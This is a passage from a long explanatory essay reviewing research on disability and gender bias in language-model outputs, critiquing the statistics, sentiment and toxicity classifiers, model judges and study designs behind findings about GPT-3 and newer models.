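Strict selection would probably even have reversed the gap. If every text were an independent draw at the average rates, the most negative of 40 sets without a disability would typically contain about five positive texts, and the most positive of 40 sets about a blind person would contain eight or nine. The sample contains seven and two respectively, so it can't consist of the most favourable sets. The paper doesn't explain whether or how the selection affected the averages.

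### Checking the numbers

The sample is too small to rule out chance. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split at least as unlikely as the observed one would occur if the groups did not really differ. The two-sided result is about 0.10 for "blind" and 0.24 for "deaf", both above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A test that compares the texts verb by verb gives similar results, about 0.13 and 0.22.

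The averages are better evidence if they cover all 40 sets, or 560 texts per group, because a gap of 30 percentage points would then be unlikely to arise by chance. But all those texts would still begin with one of the same 14 openings.

Al Amin and Kabir also see a stereotype about leadership, because GPT-3 wrote positive text for "instructs" and "supervises" when the prompt mentioned no disability and negative text when it did. But the text for "manages" was negative without a disability and positive for a blind person, and the same happened with "guides" for a deaf person. For the six verbs that involve directing or advising other people, the sample has three positive texts without a disability, two for a blind person and one for a deaf person, which is far too few to show a stereotype.

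The toxicity results are also hard to interpret. The paper lists only 13 scores per group for 14 prompts, so readers can't match them to the verbs. Half of the scores are 0.025 or lower, and a single prompt accounts for more than a third of each group's total (0.26 for "blind" and 0.25 for "deaf"). The discussion section gives "teaches" a score of 0.1 for "blind" and 0.25 for "deaf", but no position in the two lists has that pair of values.

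The paper calls these scores averages, which conflicts with the rule of taking the lowest-scoring text. If they are the lowest scores, every completion of one "blind" prompt scored at least 0.26. Forty random completions would probably not all be that abusive, so the score would more plausibly come from something they shared, such as the words of the prompt.

### Was the model GPT-3?

The paper calls the model GPT-3 throughout but doesn't name a version, and the settings it lists (do_sample, max_length and temperature) suggest that the model may have been a different one. *Create completion*, the current reference page for OpenAI's completion service, includes temperature but not the other two, and it calls the length setting max_tokens.

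The names do_sample and max_length come from Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running downloadable models. GPT-3 could not be downloaded, but EleutherAI had released GPT-Neo, an open model with a similar design. The sample code in Hugging Face's *GPT Neo* uses the same three settings as the paper. It also has do_sample switched on and a temperature of 0.9, but its maximum length is 100 instead of 20.

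This evidence is circumstantial. Al Amin and Kabir may have used GPT-3 and described its settings in terms they knew from the library. But if they ran the sample code, their results come from a model with 1.3 billion parameters rather than 175 billion.

The texts may have been even shorter than the paper suggests. According to Hugging Face's *Generation*, max_length counts tokens rather than words and includes the prompt, so a limit of 20 would leave about 16 tokens for the completion. The paper also prints every prompt with the blank marker that BERT needs, without saying whether the researchers removed it. If they left it in, a model that continues text would have treated it as part of the sentence.

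### Classifiers that react to the word

The classifiers may have created much of the gap, whichever model wrote the text. The paper cites DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for sentiment and the Detoxify library for toxicity. In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) tested both with sentences that differed only in the term for a group. Ableism is prejudice or discrimination against disabled people, including condescension and pity. The table shows DistilBERT's average scores on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The disability terms were "deaf", "blind", "autistic", "physically handicapped" and "mentally handicapped", and the other terms included "non-disabled" and "neurotypical".

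| Sentence | Disability terms | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| I am a … student. | −0.998 | 0.602 |
| I have a … friend. | −0.997 | 0.198 |
| There was a … person at school. | 0.185 | 0.998 |
| My … neighbour has a butterfly garden. | 0.874 | 0.984 |

None of these sentences is negative, but DistilBERT gave two of them almost the lowest possible score when they mentioned a disability. A pleasant detail can nearly cancel this effect, as in the sentence with the butterfly garden.

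Across all the test sentences, "blind" lowered the score by an average of 0.26 and "deaf" by 0.31. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because Venkit and colleagues also report an average drop of only 0.15 for the five disability terms together, which doesn't match their figures for the individual terms.

Suppose GPT-3 completes two prompts with the same words, producing "The person teaches children to read" and "The blind person teaches children to read". If the first sentence scores 0.2 and "blind" lowers the score by 0.26, the second scores −0.06. The classifier has no neutral label, so it labels the first sentence positive and the second negative. This would count as evidence of bias in GPT-3 in the test, even though the model wrote the same words both times.

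This could explain a large part of the result. Venkit and colleagues also measured how often DistilBERT's label changed, which was 0.31 for terms like "deaf" and "blind". If about 31% of positive labels turned negative, DistilBERT would label identical completions 64.5% positive without a disability in the prompt and about 45% positive with one. The classifier would then account for about two-thirds of the gap for blind people and more than half of the gap for deaf people. This is a rough estimate, since the sentences used to measure label changes differed from GPT-3's completions and the terms included "mentally handicapped".

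Other sentiment classifiers have similar faults. In *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, Venkit and Wilson (2021) found that TextBlob gave "My neighbour is a tall person" a score of 0 and "My neighbour is a blind person" a score of −0.5. The problem extends beyond disability. According to Hugging Face's documentation, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, a popular sentiment classifier, gives a sentence saying where a film was shot an 89% probability of being positive if the country is France and 8% if it is Afghanistan. A commenter on Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023) found that the same classifier rated "Let's go eat babies" as 97% positive.

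For toxicity, the effect depends on the word and the classifier. Detoxify's makers write in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.7%, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid". They trained one version to be less biased against particular groups. Venkit and colleagues found that "deaf" still raised that version's score by 0.067 on average, which is more than the average score of 0.047 for deaf people in the GPT-3 test. "Blind" made almost no difference, so this version's bias would not explain the toxicity scores for blind people.

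Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, found much larger effects in another toxicity classifier, Perspective. Perspective gave "I am a person" a score of 0.08, "I am a blind person" 0.39 and "I am a deaf person" 0.44. But when the researchers replaced a pronoun in each of 1,000 Reddit sentences with a respectful phrase such as "a blind person", the average score rose by only 0.007. A single word seems to matter most when the sentence contains little else, as in the GPT-3 test. Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so other researchers have little time left to repeat these measurements.

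Al Amin and Kabir acknowledge that biased classifiers may have influenced their results, and suggest having people judge the text instead. People could also notice condescending or inspirational portrayals, which a classifier may label positive. Al Amin and Kabir don't say whether the classifiers scored the prompt along with the completion. If the classifiers scored only the completion, the words "deaf" and "blind" had fewer chances to affect the scores, although a completion can repeat them.

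A simple check would be to change "The blind person" to "The person" in the finished texts and score them again. If the scores stayed low, the completions themselves would be more negative. If they rose to the level of the other texts, the classifier would have scored the texts lower because of the word "blind".

### Tests that removed the disability word

Hutchinson and colleagues used this kind of check on BERT, a related model. They had it complete sentences such as "A deaf person is", then moved the predicted word into a neutral sentence beginning "A person is" before scoring it. For most of the disabilities they tested, BERT's words were negative more often than when the prompt mentioned no disability.

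*A Study of Implicit Language Model Bias Against People With Disabilities* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2022) covered BERT and GPT-2. Its prompts combined "man", "woman" or "person" with 100 common verbs, and the researchers removed the disability term before scoring. Mentioning a disability still lowered the average score by 0.06 in both models, on a scale from −1 to 1, while terms such as "neurotypical" raised it by 0.01. For example, BERT completed "a man has" with "changed" and "a deafblind man has" with "died".

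These results make it more plausible that GPT-3 had some bias of its own, since GPT-2 was its predecessor. But the average effect is small and does not support a gap as large as the one in the GPT-3 test.

Al Amin and Kabir attribute GPT-3's behaviour to toxic text about disabled people in its training data, but they didn't examine any training data. Hutchinson and colleagues analysed a collection of online comments and found that those about mental illness contained unusually many words about guns, homelessness and drugs. A model could learn negative associations from such text. However, the collection had too few comments about other disabilities for the researchers to study deafness or blindness.

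### Combining disability with gender, race and religion

Deaf or blind people also have a gender and often a religion, and prejudice against a combination of identities may differ from prejudice against each one alone. Hassan and colleagues tested this in BERT by adding terms for race and gender identity to their disability prompts. They scored BERT's words in neutral sentences, from −1 to 1.

| Prompt mentions | Average score |
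|---|---|
| None of these | −0.013 |
| Disability | −0.088 |
| Disability and race | −0.080 |
| Disability and gender identity | −0.088 |
| All three | −0.030 |

Adding either race or gender identity to disability made no significant difference, but prompts with all three were significantly less negative than those with disability alone. Hassan and colleagues suggest this may be because there were many more prompts with all three, but a larger number would not by itself raise an average. The reason may instead be that BERT predicts bland words when a description is as unusual as "The Hispanic intersex person in a wheelchair".

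The study's gender terms included "lesbian", "transgender" and "nonbinary" but not "woman" or "man", so it can't show whether BERT treats disabled women worse than disabled men. Its disability terms included "without a disability", which may have made the disability scores less negative.

Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues (2021), in *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-Neo. Their study would be the closest comparison if the GPT-3 test really used GPT-Neo. They combined terms for disability, religion and gender into 280 prompts, such as "An autistic Muslim man", and had each model write 100 sentences per prompt. They then used DistilBERT to score the sentiment of the 224,000 sentences from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

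The average score was 0.31 without a disability term, 0.27 for "blind" and 0.25 for "deaf". Since the classifier usually gives scores near 0 or 1, these are roughly the shares of positive text. Text about blind and deaf people scored only a little lower than in the GPT-3 test, but the gaps from text without a disability term were 4 and 6 percentage points instead of 30 and 35, because that text also scored low. This may be partly because most prompts without a disability term still named a religion or a gender. In a small extra test of one GPT-Neo model, "a person" on its own averaged 0.504.

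The scores for combinations mostly followed from the scores for their parts. Nineteen combinations scored significantly lower than each of their three terms on average, and ten of them included "blind" or "deaf". Magee and colleagues describe the 19 as 8.8% of 252 prompts, but 19 is 8.8% of the 216 prompts that named both a disability and a religion.

Only "A blind Hindu woman" and "A deaf Hindu woman" also scored lower than every pair of their terms. Both averaged 0.16, compared with 0.25 to 0.27 for "blind", "deaf", "Hindu" and "woman" separately. A test of disability alone would have missed this. However, the study used the same kind of classifier as the GPT-3 test, and combinations of terms may also affect the classifier's scores. Magee and colleagues therefore checked the scores with and without the prompt, but a completion can still repeat the terms.

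One term in a prompt can also dominate the others. The prompt "A blind Muslim man" had one of the lowest scores, and a topic model of the resulting sentences produced words such as "police", "attack" and "arrested" but none about blindness. The low score therefore reflects how the models portrayed Muslims more than how they portrayed blind people.

The results also changed when Magee and colleagues made the prompts for the smallest GPT-2 model sound like the start of a story by adding "Once upon a time". The average score rose from 0.26 to 0.41. "Man" went from the lowest-scoring gender term to the highest, and "who uses a wheelchair" went from one of the highest-scoring disability terms to one of the two lowest. A ranking of groups based on bare sentence openings may therefore not hold in stories. The bias did not disappear, though, because every disability term still scored below prompts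 without one.

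## Disability stereotypes that sentiment scores miss

Many stereotypes about disabled people sound kind. In an invented example, Daniel, a 30-year-old man with Down syndrome, goes out to buy bread. His sister holds his hand at the crossing, the cashier calls him "sweetheart", and the other customers applaud when he counts out his coins. A sentiment classifier would probably rate this story as very positive because nearly every word is warm, even though the story treats a grown man like a child and presents an ordinary errand as a major achievement.

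The GPT-3 test with deaf and blind people looked only for negative or abusive text, so it could not have caught a story like this one. Later researchers looked for such stereotypes directly and found that newer models tend to write cheerfully about disability but still portray disabled people in narrow ways.

### Five common stereotypes

The dependence stereotype is that disabled people can't manage without someone else's help. The childishness stereotype is that disabled adults think and behave like children. Both encourage paternalism, which means making an adult's decisions for them as a parent would. In tragedy stories, disability ruins a person's life, and in cure stories, the happy ending comes only when the disability disappears. Inspiration stories use a disabled person to motivate everyone else, often by praising that person for doing something ordinary. Many disabled people call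 this "inspiration porn", a term Stella Young popularised in a TEDx talk.

Of the five stereotypes, only tragedy reliably makes a text sound negative. A cure story ends in joy, a story about dependence can be full of helpful friends, and an inspiration story is mostly praise.

### What disabled people noticed

In *I wouldn’t say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) asked 56 disabled people, in 19 focus groups, to talk with LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, and judge its stories. The opening prompts were for a story about "a person with disabilities" doing something ordinary, such as completing a task, seeing friends or working. The participants then questioned the chatbot about what it had written.

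In one story, a man in a wheelchair can't cross the street because there is no ramp. The barrier is realistic, but the story solves it by having a little girl carry him across. One participant who uses a wheelchair said that people in grocery stores push him out of their way without asking. In another story, a man with no legs is tired of people laughing at him, becomes a successful comedian and buys two new legs. A sentiment classifier might well rate this story as positive, although it makes having legs the reward for success.

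The chatbot's stories also showed a narrow range of disabilities. When the prompt did not name a disability, the chatbot mentioned wheelchairs more than anything else. When one group asked about invisible disabilities, the chatbot told a story about a girl with no arms or legs. It also got facts wrong. One character could not join a basketball game because he was in a wheelchair, but participants pointed out that wheelchair basketball is a well-established sport.

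Participants rarely called these stereotypes offensive or toxic. They were more likely to call them not offensive but simplistic, inaccurate or extreme. They suggested 33 other descriptions that raters could use, including "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy". They still wanted raters to look for toxicity, but thought that looking only for toxicity missed too much.

The study can't show how common each stereotype was. Participants rated some of the conversations in a survey, but Gadiraju and colleagues used those ratings only to prompt further reflection. They had no stories about non-disabled people for comparison. The moderator asked whether the chatbot was making assumptions about disability, which may have encouraged criticism. The study is most useful as a list of stereotypes to measure, identified by people who had encountered them in their own lives.

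### Rising sentiment scores

In *Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Kamaraj and colleagues adapted one of those prompts for three newer models. They asked each model for a five- or six-sentence story about a person completing a task and a short first-person self-description. The prompts covered 41 disabilities, alone and combined with gender and social class. They scored the sentiment of the texts from −1 to 1 with VADER, a program that uses a word list and a set of rules.

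The stories were very positive, averaging 0.84 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.72 for Llama 3. Nearly all of the prompts mentioned a disability. However, texts about disability alone still scored lower than texts about gender alone, as these averages for both tasks show:

| Prompt mentions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Disability only | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

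The gap is weak evidence of bias. The gender averages come from only ten texts per model, and the list of disabilities includes depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, which are hard to describe without negative words.

Li and colleagues interpret GPT-4's higher scores as a sign of better bias mitigation. Their other measure, a classifier that rates how a text portrays a group rather than its overall tone, does not clearly support this. For prompts that mentioned only a disability, it rated 66% of GPT-3.5's texts as positive and 55% of GPT-4's. With 82 texts per model, that drop could be due to chance, but it is not evidence of improvement.

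They also acknowledge that high scores may reflect inspiration porn. "Ana finished the report" is neutral. "Brave Ana finished the report, and her proud colleagues cheered" would score higher on sentiment but be more of a stereotype. Developers who measure progress by sentiment may reward a model for making this change.

### Model-written posts compared with real ones

Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, compared social media posts by models and by people to see whether this positive tone resembles how disabled people write about themselves. They asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to imagine being a person with a disability and write a post introducing themselves. Some prompts named autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. Each model wrote 360 of these posts and another 360 as simply "a person". The researchers also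 collected about 1,250 posts from Reddit forums in which disabled people wrote about themselves.

VADER rated between 96% and nearly 100% of each model's disability posts as positive, but rated 53% of the Reddit posts as negative. A classifier trained to detect signs of depression found them in 47% of the Reddit posts but in none of GPT-4o mini's, even when the model was supposed to write as a person with depression.

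Bombieri and colleagues looked for the words that best distinguished the two sets, using the same log-odds method as the study of "brilliant" characters. The models used "community", "journey", "unique", "inclusion" and "grateful" more often, while Reddit users more often wrote "job", "pain", "school", "doctor" and "money". The models' posts tended to follow a set plot in which the writer faces a challenge, grows and reaches acceptance. Many of the Reddit posts described exhaustion or frustration that had not led to anything better.

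Reddit is not a neutral standard, though, because people often visit a disability forum when something has gone wrong, and a post asking for help will sound gloomier than one introducing its author. The depression forum contributed 204 of the posts, but even if all of them were negative, about 44% of the others must have been negative too, so that forum doesn't explain the whole result.

The models also wrote almost exclusively positive posts when writing as "a person", which means that much of the cheerfulness is unrelated to disability. Comparing their posts with real introductions by disabled and non-disabled people would show how much of it is related to disability.

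If nearly every post is positive with or without a disability in the prompt, comparing the share of positive text won't show a difference. A newer model could therefore pass the kind of test that GPT-3 failed, provided that the classifier itself doesn't score texts lower for words like "blind". But Bombieri and colleagues found that in all three models, posts by imagined disabled people contained a smaller share of words for joy and a larger share of words for sadness than posts by "a person".

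Posts written as "a person" used words such as "profession", "productivity", "festival", "adventure" and "dinner" more often, while those written as a disabled person favoured "inclusion", "advocate", "proud" and "victory". Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the models associate careers and entertainment more with non-disabled people. Yet "job" was one of the words most typical of the real disabled writers.

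The evidence about careers is weaker than it looks. The words with the highest scores in the "work and career" group were "wait", "status" and "relevant". "Status" may have scored high because one prompt for "a person" included a question about experiences related to "your status", while no prompt for a disabled person did. "Career" itself scored 2.32, not far above the significance threshold of 1.96. The main lists also include only words that an emotion lexicon links to a feeling, which may leave out ordinary words for work. Counting the posts that mention the writer's job would be a more direct test.

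Newer models don't always write positively about disability either. According to Bombieri and colleagues, *AccessEval* (2025) found that models' answers were more negative, more stereotyped and less accurate when a question mentioned a disability. A model that scores well on a creative task may still score badly on advice.

### 25,000 stories about intellectual disability

*Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities* (Coffey, Krahn and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these stereotypes directly. Special Olympics, which organises sport for people with intellectual disabilities, led the study with Oregon State University. The researchers had five popular models write 25,000 short stories. Half were about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no stated diagnosis, according to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About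 Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate*. The stories covered everyday activities, such as crossing a street, playing a sport, going to a store or working.

The researchers then had a language model look for signs of bias in the stories. Special Olympics' *Is AI Fair?* (2026), the press release for the study, reports the same pattern in all five models. Characters with intellectual disabilities had more supervision and relied more on others to make decisions. The stories often treated them as childlike or inspirational, even when they were doing everyday tasks. Other characters were more hesitant to include them, and the tone was sometimes negative.

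The models also made characters with intellectual disabilities younger, even when the prompt did not give an age. A ten-year-old normally has a parent nearby, so some of the extra supervision in these stories may come from the characters' ages. That would still be bias, because the models generated the ages, but the two findings may partly measure the same thing. Comparing only stories about adults would show how much of the extra supervision remains.

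### What "over 100 times more likely" can mean

The press release gives only one effect size, which is that stories about people with intellectual disabilities were, in some cases, "over 100 times more likely to have a paternalistic tone". Without the underlying rates, this ratio could describe very different results. The table shows three possibilities with invented percentages.

| Paternalistic stories, no diagnosis | Paternalistic stories, intellectual disability | Ratio of shares | Ratio of odds |
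|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 4% | 100 | 104 |
| 0.9% | 90% | 100 | 991 |
| 10% | 92% | 9.2 | 104 |

The ratio of shares is 100 in both rows, but in the first the model almost never writes a paternalistic story about anyone, while in the second it writes one nearly every time the character has an intellectual disability.

The third row matters because researchers often report odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. News reports and press releases sometimes describe a ratio of odds as "times more likely". If that happened here, "over 100 times" could mean that about nine times as many stories were paternalistic. The press release does not say whether its figure is a ratio of odds or of chances.

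A comparison rate near zero also makes the ratio unstable. If the stories were divided equally among the models, each model wrote 2,500 per group. With 100 paternalistic stories in one group and one in the comparison group, the ratio is 100. A second paternalistic story in the comparison group would halve the ratio to 50. With none, the ratio would be infinite, and researchers would have to adjust the counts, for example by adding 0.5 to each. A group with 50 paternalistic stories would then have a ratio of 101 against a group with none, although only 2% of its stories are paternalistic.

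One would also expect a rate near zero in the comparison group, because few stories about an ordinary shopper give anyone a reason to be paternalistic. The share of paternalistic stories in the intellectual disability group would be more informative than the ratio. The phrase "in some cases" also suggests the figure comes from the largest gaps rather than the typical one.

### A judge that also wrote some of the stories

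Coffey and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as a model judge, a language model that grades texts in place of human readers. Reading 25,000 stories by hand would be difficult, and a model judge can recognise paternalism in a plot where a word list would miss it. But GPT-4-Turbo was also one of the five models tested. Disability Scoop describes the judge as a separate AI instance, which means it couldn't see the writer's conversation. When it graded GPT-4-Turbo's stories, though, it had the same training as the writer and so the same blind spots.

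A judge might be lenient towards stories that resemble its own. That could make GPT-4-Turbo look better than the other four models, but it can't explain why all five showed the same pattern.

More seriously, the judge may react to the words "intellectual disability", much as sentiment classifiers react to "deaf" and "blind". It might label a friend's offer of help as kindness in one story and as paternalism in another only because the second mentions a diagnosis. Adding a diagnosis to ordinary stories and grading them again would show whether this happens. The judge could also make the opposite mistake. If it treats constant supervision as normal, it may fail to flag it, which would make the reported gaps too small.

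Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, compared how models and disabled people rate social media comments. They collected 175 ableist comments and 25 that were not ableist. GPT-4 Turbo, three other models, 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people rated them for toxicity and ableism from 1 to 10. The table shows the average ratings.

| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
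|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

When GPT-4 Turbo rated ableist comments, its average ableism score was close to that of disabled people, but its average toxicity score was lower than theirs. This supports Coffey and colleagues' decision to have the model look for specific stereotypes instead of general toxicity.

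Two sets of ratings can have similar averages and still differ on individual comments. GPT-4 Turbo's toxicity ratings of the ableist comments correlated at only 0.36 with disabled people's, the lowest of the four models and about the same as the older classifier Perspective. Some of the largest differences involved compliments. Disabled people gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average toxicity of 9.67, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 3.80. If GPT-4 Turbo gives compliments in fiction similarly low toxicity ratings, it will miss many inspiration stories.

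Models can also overestimate ableism. Disabled people gave an ableism rating of 1.33 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A model used to judge stories might make the same mistake and penalise one in which a disabled customer objects when a cashier talks down to them, even though the story is critical of paternalism.

Some of the disagreement may arise because Phutane and colleagues gave definitions of toxicity and ableism to the human raters but not to the models. On average, only six or seven disabled people rated each comment, so the scores for single comments are imprecise. A one-line comment is also easier to judge than a story, where the meaning of an offer of help depends on the surrounding text.

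It also matters who checks the judge. In the table, non-disabled people gave ableist comments ratings about one point lower than disabled people did, so a judge that agreed perfectly with non-disabled readers would still underrate the harm that disabled people see. People with intellectual disabilities would be the most relevant readers for Coffey and colleagues' stories, but neither Phutane and colleagues nor Gadiraju and colleagues list them as a separate group of participants.

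### When support and barriers are accurate

Some disabled people need help, and many face barriers, so a story that mentions either is not necessarily stereotyped. According to the press release for Coffey and colleagues' study, many people with intellectual disabilities live independently, which implies that some don't. Participants in Gadiraju and colleagues' focus groups acknowledged that familiar stereotypes can be true of some people. They accepted negative stories if the stories were realistic and did not blame the tragedy on the disability itself. They also wanted more detail about how disabled people adapt, such as a white cane instead of a "stick". The Reddit posts in Bombieri and colleagues' study often mentioned pain, doctors and money problems, so a model that avoided those subjects would portray the people who posted there inaccurately.

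Stories can also be at fault for avoiding the subject of disability. Barron, Collis and colleagues closely read forty very short stories by ChatGPT-4 about disabled and neurodivergent children because they were concerned about how schools use such tools. They found that the stories reflected and reinforced social biases about disability, and they proposed the term "disability evasiveness" for the way non-disabled people claim not to notice disability. A story could mention a girl's wheelchair and then have her go up the stairs without explanation. An audit that only counted signs of dependence would miss this problem.

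A better audit would record separately whether a character has help and who makes the decisions. A blind man who asks a shop assistant to read him two labels and then picks the cheaper soup is still in charge. If his sister picks the soup and tells him how well he did, she has made the decision for him. Counting mentions of help would treat these stories alike. The verb lists from the gender studies could partly capture the difference, because they record who has power over whom in a sentence like "The girl carried him".

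Prompts can also include details that help rule out explanations other than stereotyping. For example, if a prompt describes a 35-year-old woman with an intellectual disability who lives alone and is going to work, nothing in it calls for a carer to walk her there. If most of the model's stories still include one, but its stories about a woman with no diagnosis don't, the difference suggests a stereotype about disability.

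A single story can't show whether the model overgeneralises, because it may describe a plausible person. Suppose 40% of adults with intellectual disabilities have someone who helps them shop, but a model includes a helper in 95% of its shopping stories about them. Each story would be realistic, but together they would make these adults seem more alike than they are. Auditors could look for surveys of how much support people receive and compare the stories with those, much as Kirk and colleagues compared GPT-2's answers with labour statistics.

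Such figures would not cover every stereotype, since no survey records how often strangers praise disabled people for everyday tasks like buying bread. An audit needs disabled readers to judge inspiration and condescension. They could grade a few hundred randomly chosen stories without knowing which model wrote them or how the model judge had scored them. Researchers could then report how often the judge's scores matched the readers' grades on each stereotype, and rely on those scores for the remaining thousands of stories only where agreement was high.

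## Gender in the stories of newer models

GPT-3's stories had more male characters than female ones, gave the women less power and focused more on their looks. Most newer models usually write about a woman when the prompt names a job, but male characters still dominate when it asks for a simple children's story or one about a talking animal. The differences in how newer models portray women and men are mostly in the same direction as in GPT-3's stories.

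### More women at work

For *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for stories about a day in the life of people in 66 jobs, without mentioning gender. Women made up 66% of the main characters. People in an earlier survey had associated half of these jobs with women and half with men, so a model that followed their stereotypes would have written about as many men as women. Spillner collected 2,102 stories but calculated the 66% from 1,782 of them, 27 per job, to give every job equal weight.

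GPT-3.5 put women in some prestigious jobs associated with men, but hardly ever put men in jobs associated with women. Nearly all the jobs associated with women had only female characters, so women must have had roughly a third of the jobs associated with men to bring their overall share to 66%. Women were 97% of the doctors and at least 80% of the lawyers, dentists and astronauts. Pilots, professors and chefs were fairly evenly split, while butchers, carpenters and computer programmers were mostly men.

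Chen and colleagues found the same surplus of women in ten later models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They had each model write 75 story openings about a person in each of 106 occupations. Women were the main characters in 65% to just over 80% of the stories, depending on the model. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, while at least 80% were men in only five.

*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) reports a smaller surplus of women, in invented profiles of workers rather than stories. Across 41 occupations, women are modestly over-represented on average compared with US labour statistics, while men are most over-represented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

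*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found that the numbers of women and men differed by only about 2% across 25 occupations. However, the models may have balanced the genders across each batch of stories. After the researchers applied their method for reducing bias, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote exactly 12 stories about women and 12 about men for 21 of the 25 occupations. If the gender in each story were an independent coin toss, only about four occupations would split so evenly. Chen and colleagues started a new conversation for every story, which is closer to what happens when somebody asks for just one.

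### The jobs kept their stereotypes

A model can write more women into every job and still make nursing the most female job and carpentry one of the most male. To test for this, Chen and colleagues ranked the 106 occupations by their share of male characters and compared the ranking with two others, one from a survey of which jobs people associate with men or women and one from US labour statistics.

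They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of jobs in two rankings. It is 1 if all pairs are in the same order and −1 if all are reversed. For all ten models, the stories agreed better with the survey than with the labour statistics. Gemma 2 2B had the highest agreement with the survey, with a tau of 0.74, compared with 0.66 for the labour statistics. Ignoring ties, about 87% of its pairs were in the same order as in the survey, and about 83% as in the statistics.

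Chen and colleagues conclude that the models reflect people's stereotypes more than the actual workforce. The difference is small for some models, such as GPT-4o (0.57 for stereotypes and 0.54 for the workforce), and part of it may come from the data. For example, the survey rates "writer" and "author" separately, while the labour statistics have one figure for both. This could lower the agreement with the statistics even if the models matched both equally well. The high agreement with both rankings is a safer finding, and shows that the models' ordering of jobs by gender stayed largely traditional.

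### Did instruction training add the women?

Spillner and Chen et al. both suspected that training models to follow instructions had caused the surplus of women, perhaps because developers had tried to correct older stereotypes. As evidence, Chen et al. gave the same task to GPT-2 XL, an older model without such training, and 82% of its main characters were men. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on different text, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction training.

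Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) made a better comparison in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, using OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes a copy from each stage of training. They tested the base model, which only continues text, and the copies from three later stages. In these stages the model learned to imitate example responses, then to favour responses that had been preferred over others, and finally to solve tasks whose answers a program can check. Each copy wrote short narratives about workers in 15 occupations from prompts that gave the person's job and education but not their gender.

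The table shows how much each stage raised the odds of a female character compared with the base model. The last column shows the share of women each stage would produce if the base model wrote equal numbers of women and men.

| Copy of OLMo 3 | Odds compared with base model | 95% confidence interval | Women, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example responses | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
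| After preferred responses | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| After checkable tasks | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

The increase over the base model is clear, but the three confidence intervals overlap so much that the later training stages may have added little. Some of the increase could also come from the wording of the prompts, because the base model continued an unfinished first-person description, while the other copies were instructed to write about someone. Giving all four copies the unfinished description would show how much the wording contributed.

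Instruction training is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. For nearly all of the 84 jobs that Gadhia and colleagues considered for the study, the base model already wrote a higher share of women than the US workforce has. The example responses don't explain the later rise either. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the workers they mentioned in the 15 chosen occupations were men.

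A model can add women without changing how jobs rank by their share of female characters if it multiplies the odds of a female character by the same amount in every job. Suppose the base model makes 50% of professors and 2% of carpenters female. Tripling the odds raises the share to 75% for professors and about 6% for carpenters. Gadhia and colleagues assumed the same multiplier for every job, so their calculation can't by itself prove that the ranking stayed the same. But they also charted each job separately, and the male-dominated ones remained the least likely to have female characters.

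### Without a job in the prompt, men return

The surplus of women largely disappears in stories that aren't about work. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) collected 148,082 short children's stories from five models. They counted male and female names and other gendered words in each story, then subtracted the female share from the male share. When the prompt asked only for a simple story that a child could understand, four of the models favored male words, with average differences between 0.39 and 0.47. The smallest model was nearly balanced, at −0.06.

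GPT-4o's difference of 0.43 means that about 72% of the gendered words in its stories were male. Yet Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o was one of the models that wrote mostly about women. The first measure covers every character and the second only the main one, but that is unlikely to explain such a large contrast. Differences in the prompts are a more plausible reason. GPT-3.5 had a similar split. Spillner found mostly women in its stories about jobs, but Huang and colleagues found that it favoured male protagonists when it turned a prompt written with "I" or "you" into a story about somebody else.

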